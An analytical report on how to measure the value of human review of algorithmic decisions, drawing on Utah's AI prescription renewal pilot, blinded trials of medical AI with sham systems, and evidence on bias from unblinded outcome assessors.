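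Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes a contract with three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Only the first phase is human review as defined here, because in the later phases the AI's decision takes effect before anyone looks at it.

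Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same number as the contract summary, but Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The difference is large because the system covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients in total could mean little more than one patient per drug.

State officials gave no number in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a reply to the state medical licensing board's request to suspend the pilot. They wrote that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. They refused the request on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Doctors were still doing so according to a Hungarian news report from October, Origo's *Már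 gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results Utah has published from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the referral too cautious in 31% of them. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

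Early checks like these are much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. If the AI often confused two drugs or ignored reported side effects, a few hundred reviews would probably reveal it. But if doctors check 250 patients and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% interval. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. If doctors notice only 60% of serious errors, the upper limit rises to 2%.

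An agreement rate of 91% is also weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong. Doctors object to a renewal either because they catch an error or because they question a sound decision, so the share of recommendations they object to is e·c + (1 − e)·f, in the notation used earlier. Many combinations of these rates give 9%. If doctors question 9% of sound renewals, the AI may have made no errors. If they catch 60% of errors and question 2% of sound renewals, it was wrong in 12% of its recommendations. If they catch 30% and question 0.5%, it was wrong in 29%. These rates are invented, and a 29% error rate is hard to believe for routine renewals, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to rule it out.

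In Utah, a second doctor reviewed each renewal that the first did not approve. The second doctor agreed with the AI in about two thirds of these cases, bringing the share of all recommendations approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This suggests that many of the first doctors' objections were unnecessary. But the published figures include no second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved, where any missed errors would be.

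Doctors also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a patient's full medical record may show falling kidney function or a new diagnosis that the pharmacy records lack. If nobody involved has seen that information, a careful doctor will approve the same unsafe renewal as a careless one.

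Agreement between reviewers and an algorithm can rise without the algorithm getting better. In the running example, the algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases. Reviewers who catch 60% of its errors and override 2% of its correct outputs agree with it in 95.1% of cases. After their scrutiny fades and these rates fall to 30% and 0.5%, they agree with it in 98% of cases, although its error rate hasn't changed. An agency that ended review once agreement passed, say, 97% could end it because reviewers were checking less carefully. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state signed, requires monthly reports of agreement rates. These would be easier to interpret if the state occasionally had an independent doctor recheck approved renewals.

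Doctors may review more carefully than usual in these early checks, when the task is new and they know that the state, the press and a sceptical medical board are watching. Their early verdicts would then give a better estimate of the AI's error rate than later ones. But the early checks would also overstate what the agency loses by removing the doctors, who would catch fewer errors once they had settled into the work.

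Utah might give up little, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review. Anthropic used a measured capture rate to support its decision to replace manual approval in Claude Code, whereas Utah's published figures measure agreement and include no estimate of how many errors the doctors caught.

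The AI and its patients may also change after the checks end. Doctronic's founders want to add more drugs, and one of them told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That might improve the system, but the early results would then apply to an older version. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool substantially after adoption without facing the scrutiny it got at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first users may also be unusual. The policy office says it cannot yet characterise the system's safety with confidence, partly because it does not know how the people who choose to use it differ from other patients.

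The amount of early evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a second Utah pilot, of a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% a month. If the first 100 cases had no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. That rate may be tolerable when the harm is redness and dry skin, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

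Monthly sampling after review ends can find faults that the early checks missed, but only after some patients have received the wrong drug. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 renewals a month, doctors check 100 of them at random, and a new fault affects 1% of renewals. If doctors recognise the fault 60% of the time, they have a 45% chance of noticing it in the first month and an 84% chance within three. After three months, about 30 patients will have received a faulty renewal.

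## Can reviewers be blinded at all?

Researchers can hide from a reviewer whether an output came from an algorithm or a person, and whether the software assisting her is real. But she will still know that she is reviewing a case, so blinding does not help when a study compares human review with automated-only processing.

| Comparison | What researchers can hide from the reviewer | What she still knows |
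|---|---|---|
| An algorithm's first answer against a person's | Who or what gave the answer | That she is reviewing it |
| Assisting software against no software | Whether the software is real, if the control arm has a sham system (a fake version) | That software may be helping her |
| Human review against automated-only processing | Nothing useful | That she is reviewing |

Researchers can also hide the purpose of a study. In the colonoscopy trial *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, endoscopists knew which patients were examined with the software but not the study's design or aims. Hiding the aims may make doctors less likely to try to produce the result the researchers want, although doctors who see software switched on for some patients and off for others can probably guess the aim.

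### Hiding who made the first reading

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared how cardiologists treated first readings by an AI and by sonographers, the technicians who take ultrasound images. The readings measured ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

The researchers took 3,495 heart scans made at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in 2019 and randomly assigned each one to an AI or a sonographer for the first reading. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the scans with the chamber already outlined and could adjust the outline, which changed the measurement. Both kinds of reading appeared in the hospital's usual reporting software. The AI could have outlined every heartbeat, but the researchers showed only one so that extra outlines would not reveal which readings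 were the AI's. They also made the AI use one or two camera views in the same proportions as the sonographers.

Cardiologists changed 16.8% of the AI's readings and 27.2% of the sonographers' by more than 5 percentage points. They made at least some change to 63.2% of the AI's readings and 69.4% of the sonographers'.

Fewer changes could mean that the AI was more accurate or that its mistakes were harder to notice. To check, He and colleagues compared the final measurements with those that cardiologists had reported for the same scans in ordinary care. The average difference was 6.3 points after an AI reading and 7.2 after a sonographer's, which favours the AI slightly. But even after an AI reading, half the final measurements differed from the earlier ones by more than 5 points. Because there is no certain right answer for each scan, the trial cannot give a capture rate.

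Reviewers at work usually know that an algorithm produced the output, and may trust or distrust it for that reason. Blinding the cardiologists removes this influence, so the 16.8% may differ from how often they would change readings labelled as the AI's.

### Could the cardiologists tell?

After each scan, the researchers asked the cardiologist to guess who had made the first reading or to answer "unsure". They summarised the answers with Bang's blinding index, which is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all the answers in that arm, including "unsure". An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, and 1 means that every answer was a right guess. Researchers usually call blinding good if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2.

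| Actual source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (1,740 scans) | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.075 |
| Sonographer (1,755 scans) | 418 | 573 | 764 | 0.088 |

He and colleagues swap the two index values in their text, but their counts give this order. Both values are well within the usual limits. Still, when cardiologists guessed, they were right 57% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck over almost 2,000 guesses. The limits are also generous, since a reviewer who recognised the source for certain in a fifth of cases and guessed the rest correctly half the time would score 0.2.

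The cardiologists' beliefs about the source seem to have made little difference. They changed the AI's readings by an average of 3.6 points when they thought an AI had made them and 3.4 when they thought a sonographer had. For the sonographers' readings, the averages were 3.8 and 4.0. The AI's advantage came mostly from scans where the cardiologists were unsure of the source, on which they changed the AI's readings by an average of only 1.9 points. But they guessed the source after editing, so a large correction may have prompted them to guess rather than say they were unsure.

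*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* used a similar design with brain scans of newborns. Senior radiologists reviewed readings by an AI or junior radiologists. They identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and wrongly in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. The index was 0.007 for the AI's readings and −0.031 for the junior radiologists'. The senior radiologists had to judge the source before making their own diagnosis, which may have made them think about the source more than they would at work.

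Reviewers can also be blinded to the source of a list of recommendations. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed the diagnoses and orders from 80 patient visits without knowing whether one of two models or the patient's own clinician had produced them.

### A sham system for endoscopists

If the algorithm assists someone who would do the job anyway, the control arm can have a sham system. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried this at a hospital in Sichuan, China, in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. Polyp-detection software usually marks suspicious spots on the endoscopist's screen, so she can tell whether it is on. Wang and colleagues instead sent its output to a second monitor that only an observer could see.

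A computer randomly assigned each patient to the real system or the sham. While the endoscopist searched, an observer watched a second monitor and reported its alerts. In *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) say that the observer reported an alert only if the endoscopist had not already found the spot. Neither the patient nor the endoscopist knew which system was running.

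Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham. The odds ratio was 1.36 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). The polyps that endoscopists missed and the software found were typically small, flat and the same colour as their surroundings, and often partly behind a fold or at the edge of the picture. Such polyps are hard for even a skilled doctor to see, so the software itself plausibly made the difference.

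The detection rate was 1.23 times as high with the real system. Since the endoscopists could not tell the arms apart, extra effort with the real system is unlikely to explain this gain. But the trial is too small to show whether awareness inflated the results of unblinded trials. A rough calculation gives an interval of 1.02 to 1.49, which includes both the ratio of 1.21 from the pooled randomized trials and the ratios of 1.11 to 1.13 from routine use.

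In both arms, an observer beside the endoscopist was ready to point out what she had missed, which gave her a reason to search carefully. This pressure was the same in both arms, so it cannot explain the gap between 34% and 28%. But neither figure shows what endoscopists find when they work alone. A spoken report may also be harder to ignore than a box on a screen, so the software might add less without an observer.

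Few trials of polyp-detection software have tried to blind the endoscopist. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, classed every randomized trial of detection software it covered as unblinded. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* describes blinding the endoscopist as unfeasible because the software is interactive. Researchers testing a language-model assistant in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reached the same conclusion and blinded the patients and follow-up interviewers instead.

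### A sham for brain scans

IDEAL, a trial that Shi and colleagues planned in their 2024 protocol, uses a sham but no observer. It tests software that looks for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on CT scans of the brain's blood vessels. Shi and colleagues wanted a blinded trial because clinicians in almost all earlier studies knew when they were working with AI. That knowledge may make clinicians feel pressure to outperform the AI or rely on it too much, and either reaction can hide what the software contributes.

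The sham system was trained on the same 16,422 scans as the real one, but to miss aneurysms while raising about as many false alarms.

| On 1,810 test scans | Real system | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an aneurysm whom it flagged | 93% | 2% |
| Patients without one whom it cleared | 79% | 80% |

A workstation randomly assigns each scan to the real system or the sham. A junior radiologist reads the scan without help and enters the position of each aneurysm she finds. This first reading cannot depend on which system was assigned, because she has not seen any suggestions yet. The workstation then shows her only the suggestions that do not match her findings, and she decides whether to change her report. A senior radiologist sees the same suggestions and checks the report.

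The suggestions could still reveal the arm. In IDEAL, about 12% of patients are expected to have an aneurysm, and radiologists with the sham are expected to detect about 65% of them. In 1,000 patients, the real system would then give about 185 false alarms and flag at least 34 aneurysms the radiologist had missed. The sham would give about 176 false alarms and flag at most two or three missed aneurysms. A false alarm would therefore barely help the radiologist identify the arm, but a suggestion that correctly flags a missed aneurysm would almost certainly come from the real system. Shi and colleagues plan to use Bang's index to check how well the blinding holds.

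The protocol called for 6,450 patients at 25 hospitals, which had to switch off any other aneurysm software during recruitment. I found no results from the trial itself. Tundra Space's *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a copy of the trial's registry entry last updated in October 2025, lists 21 hospitals and an expected completion date of December 2026. Another copy, on Syfrah, lists the protocol as the only publication.

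Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested their sham in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, in which 28 radiologists read scans of 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The radiologists' sensitivity, the share of patients with aneurysms whom they identified, was 20.7 percentage points higher with the real system than with the sham. Their specificity, the share of patients without aneurysms whom they cleared, was the same with both.

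### Equal vigilance is not routine vigilance

Blinding makes reviewers equally vigilant in both arms, but they may still be more vigilant than in routine work. A radiologist who cannot tell the real system from the sham has no reason to try harder with one than the other, though she may try harder with both because she knows she is in a trial.

Extra vigilance during a trial can distort even the comparison between the arms. Suppose 100 patients have an adenoma, and software points out half of those the endoscopist misses. In routine work she finds 60 alone, so the software adds 20. In a blinded trial she concentrates harder and finds 80 alone, so it adds only 10. In this invented example she is equally vigilant in both arms, but the trial understates the software's benefit in routine work by half. The ceiling effect described earlier can therefore occur even in a blinded trial.

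Blinding helps even less when comparing human review with automated-only processing, where the estimate includes the whole observation effect. A researcher could have reviewers check every case and secretly ignore their decisions in a random half, but this would not remove the observation effect, and it would let through errors that reviewers had caught.

A blinded trial can still show how behaviour changes over time. Shi and colleagues plan to compare radiologists' accuracy in the first seven days of IDEAL with their accuracy in the last seven. A decline would suggest that the radiologists were more careful at first, although they would still know at the end that they were in a trial.

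### What a sham costs

A convincing sham has to raise false alarms, and some reviewers will believe them. In the 2025 test, radiologists working alone correctly identified patients with aneurysms in 823 of 1,400 readings. After seeing the sham's suggestions, they abandoned 44 of those correct answers and corrected only seven of their 577 misses, which lowered their sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points. Their specificity fell by the same amount, or about 180 extra false alarms in 7,000 readings of patients without aneurysms.

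Shi and colleagues conclude that the sham did not compromise performance, because the loss was within the five-point margin they had set. But the confidence interval for the loss, 1.4 to 3.8 points, excludes zero, so the sham probably did reduce performance somewhat. In a trial with real patients, the sham could leave a few people with undetected aneurysms.

IDEAL has a second radiologist check every report. It will also halt the study at a hospital if the rate of positive findings falls by more than 5% from the previous three months. That rule is hard to apply. A typical participating hospital would find about 20 patients with aneurysms a month, so a 5% fall would mean one fewer patient, which could easily happen by chance. If the rule means five percentage points, a hospital could lose more than half of its usual findings before the study stopped there.

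The sham also makes the real system look better. In the 2025 test, the real system raised sensitivity by 20.7 points compared with the sham but by only 18.1 compared with radiologists working alone, so radiologists did 2.6 points worse with the sham than alone. IDEAL's planners expect a gain of about 10 points over the sham, and a similar drop would account for about a quarter of that gain.

False alarms in one arm can also affect the other if the same people work in both. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* describes a non-randomized study of eight expert endoscopists in Seoul. According to *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, they found adenomas in 50.4% of patients with software that gave few false alarms, 43.4% with software that gave many, and 44.3% without software. The researchers think frequent false alarms made the endoscopists pay less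 attention to alerts.

In IDEAL, radiologists get suggestions from both systems without knowing which is which. By the planners' figures, about one in six of the real system's extra suggestions would be right, but mixing in the sham's suggestions would lower this to about one in eleven. Radiologists who learn to expect one in eleven may dismiss good suggestions they would have taken seriously in routine use. This would make the real system look worse, so the sham could bias the result in either direction.

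Blinding also makes consent difficult. Radiologists who are told that half the suggestions are fake may distrust all of them, but hiding this is deception. IDEAL asks patients for written consent to a trial involving AI and lets them opt out. In the trial planned in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, clinicians in the control group would not know that the model existed. The patients' consent forms would describe a study to improve influenza diagnosis without mentioning AI, so patients who object to AI involvement would not know there was anything to refuse.

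Finally, a sham control arm does not resemble real practice, since no hospital would install software that misses 98% of aneurysms. A hospital deciding whether to buy the real system needs to compare it with radiologists working as they do now. Researchers can add a third arm with no software, as the 2025 test did in effect, but the radiologists will know when they are in it.

Another design avoids the sham by hiding the software from reviewers. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, in which software analysed 3,856 scans while radiologists read the same scans as usual, without seeing its findings. The radiologists detected 71.8% of the aneurysms and the software 84.6%. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists' reports had missed, which could have raised detection by 39%. It also produced 46 false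 alarms.

These figures describe radiologists in routine work, but not how they would have responded to the software's suggestions. IDEAL's planners seem to expect radiologists to reject many correct suggestions. By their figures, for every 100 patients with aneurysms, the real system flags at least 28 whom radiologists would otherwise miss, but they expect it to raise the number detected by only 10. If Northwell's radiologists had also accepted about a third of the correct suggestions, detection would have risen by about 13%.

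## Who should judge whether a decision was wrong, and what may they see?

The outcome assessor should have had no part in the decisions and should not know which arm a case came from. She may see the facts of the case and the final decision, but not the reviewer's notes, the edit history or a label showing what the algorithm first recommended. Reviewers inevitably know that they are reviewing, so the assessor is the most important person left to blind.

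In a drug trial with a convincing placebo, assessors are usually blind without any extra effort. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found that the odds of reporting a blinded assessor were 75 times as high in trials that reported blinding their patients as in trials that did not. In a trial of human review, researchers have to arrange the assessor's blinding themselves.

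A reviewer who tries harder because she is being studied actually makes better or worse decisions during the trial, whereas an unblinded assessor who is biased can report an improvement even when the decisions are no better.

### A false reduction in errors

Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases and 50 wrong final decisions, so review did not reduce errors. The assessor knows which arm each case came from. She recognises 90% of the wrong decisions in the automated-only arm but 75% in the reviewed arm, where she assumes a person has already checked the decision. On average, she therefore finds 45 errors in the automated-only arm and 37.5 in the reviewed arm, and review appears to reduce errors by about 17%.

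The table applies the same assessor to two other cases.

| Truly wrong, automated-only arm | Truly wrong, reviewed arm | True change | Errors reported | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | None | 45 against 37.5 | 17% fewer |
| 50 | 39 | 22% fewer | 45 against 29.3 | 35% fewer |
| 50 | 60 | 20% more | 45 against 45 | None |

In the last row, reviewers made things worse and the trial missed it.

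With 1,000 cases in each arm, a careful analyst would attribute the gap between 45 and 37.5 reported errors to chance. With 20,000 in each arm, the gap would be between 900 and 750, and the false result would be statistically significant.

An imperfect assessor can still give a fair comparison. If she recognises 75% of wrong decisions in both arms, she reports no difference when there is none. When reviewers have cut errors from 50 to 39, she reports a fall from 37.5 to 29.3, which is the correct reduction of 22%.

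### How the assessor comes to favour one arm

The reviewer's notes are one source of bias in an assessor's judgment. Suppose a caseworker lets an algorithm's refusal of a benefit stand and writes that the applicant's bank statements are out of date. An assessor who reads the note has a ready reason to accept the refusal. In the automated-only arm, the same refusal comes with no explanation, so she has to check the statements herself and may find that they are current.

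A second problem arises if the assessor checks only the cases that reviewers changed, which is tempting because they are few and the disagreement makes them interesting. In the running example, scaled down to a tenth of its size, the algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 30 of these errors, miss 20 and make 19 correct outputs wrong. An assessor who checks only the 49 overrides finds the 19 new errors but none of the 20 missed ones. If she checks the automated-only arm in full, she counts 50 errors there and 19 in the reviewed arm, a reduction of 62%. The reviewed arm actually has 39 errors, a reduction of 22%.

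Scoring reviewers by the share of their overrides that were right is inadequate because it ignores the errors they missed. These reviewers score 61%. Others who corrected only 15 errors and changed five right outputs to wrong ones would score 75%, but they would miss 35 errors and leave slightly more wrong decisions overall. Utah's published figures on prescription renewals also leave out missed errors.

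Medical trials have both problems when a committee rechecks the judgments of clinicians who know the treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues excluded such trials from their 2012 review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, which compared blinded and unblinded assessors. They explained that these committees often already know the clinician's verdict, or recheck only the events that clinicians reported.

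The third problem is harder to spot because it can persist even with perfect blinding. Researchers often mark decisions against an answer key, and whoever wrote the key may have seen the algorithm's output. Suppose the algorithm was wrong in 50 cases. Reviewers corrected 30 of these errors, missed 20, and spoiled 19 cases that the algorithm had got right, so review reduced the number of errors from 50 to 39, or by 22%. Now suppose the key's writer accepted the algorithm's wrong answer in 10 of the 50 cases, six that reviewers corrected and four that they missed. Marked against this key, the automated-only arm has 40 errors. The reviewed arm has 41, made up of 16 missed errors, the 19 spoiled cases and the six corrections that contradict the key. The key hides the real reduction even if the assessor who applies it doesn't know which arm each decision came from.

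If the person writing the answer key saw the reviewer's final decision instead, the bias would favour review. That person should see only the facts of the case.

### Two assessors for the same patients

Hróbjartsson's team measured the effect of unblinded assessors by finding trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Differences between patients, hospitals or treatments cannot explain a gap between the two assessors' judgments.

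The 2012 review pooled 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessment exaggerated the benefit of treatment by about 36%.

| | Treatment failures found by blinded assessors | Found by unblinded assessors | Unblinded as a share of blinded |
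|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 649 | 421 | 65% |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | 82% |

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, especially the treated patients. This pattern is close to the 75% and 90% in the invented example, although the blinded counts are not a perfect standard either.

Assessors can create a large bias with very few wrong verdicts. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the two kinds of assessor. In the invented example, 7.5 wrong verdicts in 1,000 produce the false reduction.

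Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found a similar bias in 16 trials that rated patients on a scale. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68%, with a wide interval of 14% to 230%. The largest gap came from a trial of wrinkle fillers, in which the doctor who gave the treatment inspected patients' faces and found more than three times the benefit that three blinded investigators found in photographs. Some of that gap could come from the difference between judging a face and judging a photograph.

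The following year, the team published a third review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, on outcomes measured as the time until an event. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), unblinded assessors in these trials exaggerated the benefit by about 27% (interval 7 to 43%).

None of these averages can safely be used to correct the results of a particular trial. In the 2012 review, the ratio in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the pooled figure to adjust results. Some assessors hope the treatment works, others are neutral, and a conscientious one may overcorrect to avoid seeming biased. A researcher who wants the trial to vindicate human judgment and one who wants to automate the job could bias the same trial in opposite directions.

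### A larger study that found no average difference

Moustgaard's MetaBLIND study compared trials that had blinded a given group of people with trials of the same treatment that had not, using 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. For blinding of assessors in trials with subjective outcomes, it compared 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), so trials without blinded assessors did not, on average, report larger benefits.

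This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier reviews, because the intervals overlap. The 2012 interval extends down to an exaggeration of 4%, and the MetaBLIND interval extends up to 14%, so an average bias between those figures would fit both.

The two sets of trials also differed. Most trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, and the clinician often judged the result. About half of MetaBLIND's 397 trials tested drugs, and some of their "subjective" outcomes, such as heart rate, leave little room for opinion. Restricting MetaBLIND's analysis to highly subjective outcomes did not reveal a bias either. The estimate was 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63), slightly in the opposite direction to the expected bias, but the interval is too wide to settle the question.

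Comparing different trials is also a cruder method. Moustgaard's team had to infer from many publications who was blinded, and the measured difference would shrink if some trials counted as unblinded had used blinded assessors. Other differences between trials could distort the result too. But Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials without blinding tend to have other flaws, which would normally make the effect of blinding look larger, so confounding is not a good explanation for finding no effect.

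Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) pooled studies of both kinds and found that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. It rated the certainty of this evidence as low for comparisons between different trials and moderate for comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found no average difference in reported harms between those with and without blinded assessors (ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07).

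The study of harms did find a difference for care providers. When it left out trials with no harmful events, the ratio for trials that had not blinded care providers was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87). Care providers may affect the record of harms before any assessor sees it. Similarly, in human review, the reviewer may write much of the file that the assessor later reads, and blinding the assessor would not correct a one-sided file.

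For a trial of human review, comparisons within trials are the better guide because they show how people assess the same cases when they know which arm each case came from. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to dismiss every trial with an unblinded assessor. Moustgaard's team still recommends blinding, which costs little compared with running the trial.

### Hiding the arm in a simulated clinic

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how to blind assessors when the doctors know which arm a consultation is in. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. Each consultation was randomly assigned to run with or without diagnostic suggestions from an AI assistant. Although the assistant made no decisions for the doctors to check, assessors face the same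 problem as in studies of human review.

Three other family doctors judged whether each diagnosis was correct. They received the doctor's diagnoses, the AI's suggestions and the reference diagnosis, with anything that could identify the arm removed. Suggestions that appeared only for assisted consultations would have revealed the arm, so the researchers had the assistant generate them in the background for unassisted consultations too.

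The reference diagnoses came with the cases, which an earlier panel of seven doctors had validated, so nobody saw the assistant's output when writing them. The researchers decided beforehand how to grade near misses. For example, a broader category counted as correct only if a family doctor could not have identified the exact subtype. The three judges agreed closely, and the majority verdict was final.

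The analysts knew which consultations were assisted, but they worked from a locked file of the adjudicators' verdicts, which they could not change. This matters because at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. After adjustment, the doctors listed a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones.

Showing the adjudicators the AI's suggestions was a weakness. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's leading suggestion in 73% of assisted consultations and 55% of unassisted ones. This gave adjudicators only a slight clue to which consultations were assisted, since one who guessed "assisted" whenever the two matched would have been right 61% of the time. But a plausible suggestion might also have influenced an adjudicator's view of the doctor's answer. Researchers could avoid this by having separate panels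 judge the doctors' diagnoses and the AI's.

In a trial of human review, researchers also need to put decisions from both arms into the same format, because differences can reveal which arm a decision came from. An algorithm may produce a code while a reviewer writes a paragraph, and a time stamp can show that a decision took two seconds. Reviewers may also telephone applicants and learn new facts. Keeping these facts in the files for only one arm would identify that arm, but removing them could make a sound override look wrong. An independent clerk can instead collect the same facts for the sampled cases in both arms.

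Blinded assessors can still learn which group a participant is in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a systematic review, describes a pilot trial that asked its assessors to guess each participant's group. Their guesses were associated with the real allocation, possibly because participants made revealing remarks. An appeal letter that mentions "the lady who looked at my case" would be similarly revealing. Researchers can check for this by asking assessors to guess and then calculating Bang's index, as the cardiology trial did for its reviewers.

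### What reporting guidelines require

CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials, requires researchers to state whom they blinded and how. Its 2025 edition gives outcome assessors and data analysts as examples of people who may be blinded. CONSORT-AI, the 2020 extension for AI trials, adds items on the version of the algorithm, how its output fed into decisions and the analysis of its errors, but none on blinding, so the general requirement applies unchanged. Cusacovich and colleagues used CONSORT-EHEALTH, a version for web-based trials, which also requires researchers to state who was not blinded.

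STARD, the checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, requires researchers to state whether the people who set the reference answer had access to the test result, which could have influenced their answer. A report on human review should likewise state whether the assessor had access to the algorithm's output, and whether the assessor judged all cases or only the overridden ones.

These are rules for reporting, so a trial with an unblinded assessor can comply by saying so. Some reports are also incomplete. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) examined 52 trials of treatments that, like human review, are hard to disguise. Researchers reported blinded assessors in 44 of them, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings, but the reports on five of those 18 did not explain how the researchers kept the assessors blind.

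### When facts cannot settle the answer

A pathologist can determine what kind of polyp a patient had, but there is no comparable test for whether an applicant is too ill to work or whether an online post is harassment or satire. Rules narrow the range of acceptable answers to such questions, though two competent officials may still disagree.

In such cases, at least two assessors should judge each decision before seeing or discussing each other's verdicts. The researchers should report how often the assessors agreed, but the percentage of agreement across all decisions is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two assessors each mark 50 of 1,000 decisions as wrong, and 30 of these are the same decisions. They agree on 96% of all decisions, but on only 30 of the 70 that at least one of them marked as wrong.

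Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two people who each marked 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. The three adjudicators in the Spanish study scored about 0.90 on a version of kappa for several judges, but they had a reference diagnosis to compare with, so a panel judging benefit claims should expect a lower score.

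Assessors can agree closely and still be biased, since they may share a bias. The wrinkle scale in the 2013 review had an agreement score of 0.87 in a separate study, but the trial that used it had the largest bias of any trial in the review. Training unblinded assessors until they agree is therefore no substitute for blinding them.

A third assessor can break ties, but a majority vote doesn't show how close the case was. If two of three assessors would remove a post and one would keep it, calling the decision to keep it "wrong" overstates the certainty of that judgment. Researchers can instead record the share of assessors who object to each decision and compare the average share in the two arms. They can also ask whether a decision was defensible under the rules, as an appeal body often would.

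Honest disagreement makes a blinded trial less sensitive but doesn't bias it towards either arm. Suppose blinded assessors recognise 75% of wrong decisions and call 2% of right ones wrong. If reviewers cut errors from 50 to 39 in 1,000 decisions, the assessors will report a fall from about 56 to 48, a 14% reduction instead of the real 22%. The researchers will need more cases to detect the effect.

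The assessors should judge a random sample of cases from both arms, shuffled together, including cases where the reviewer did not override the algorithm. The sample must be large when errors are rare. With 1,000 cases from each arm, the assessors would find about 50 errors in one and 39 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce.

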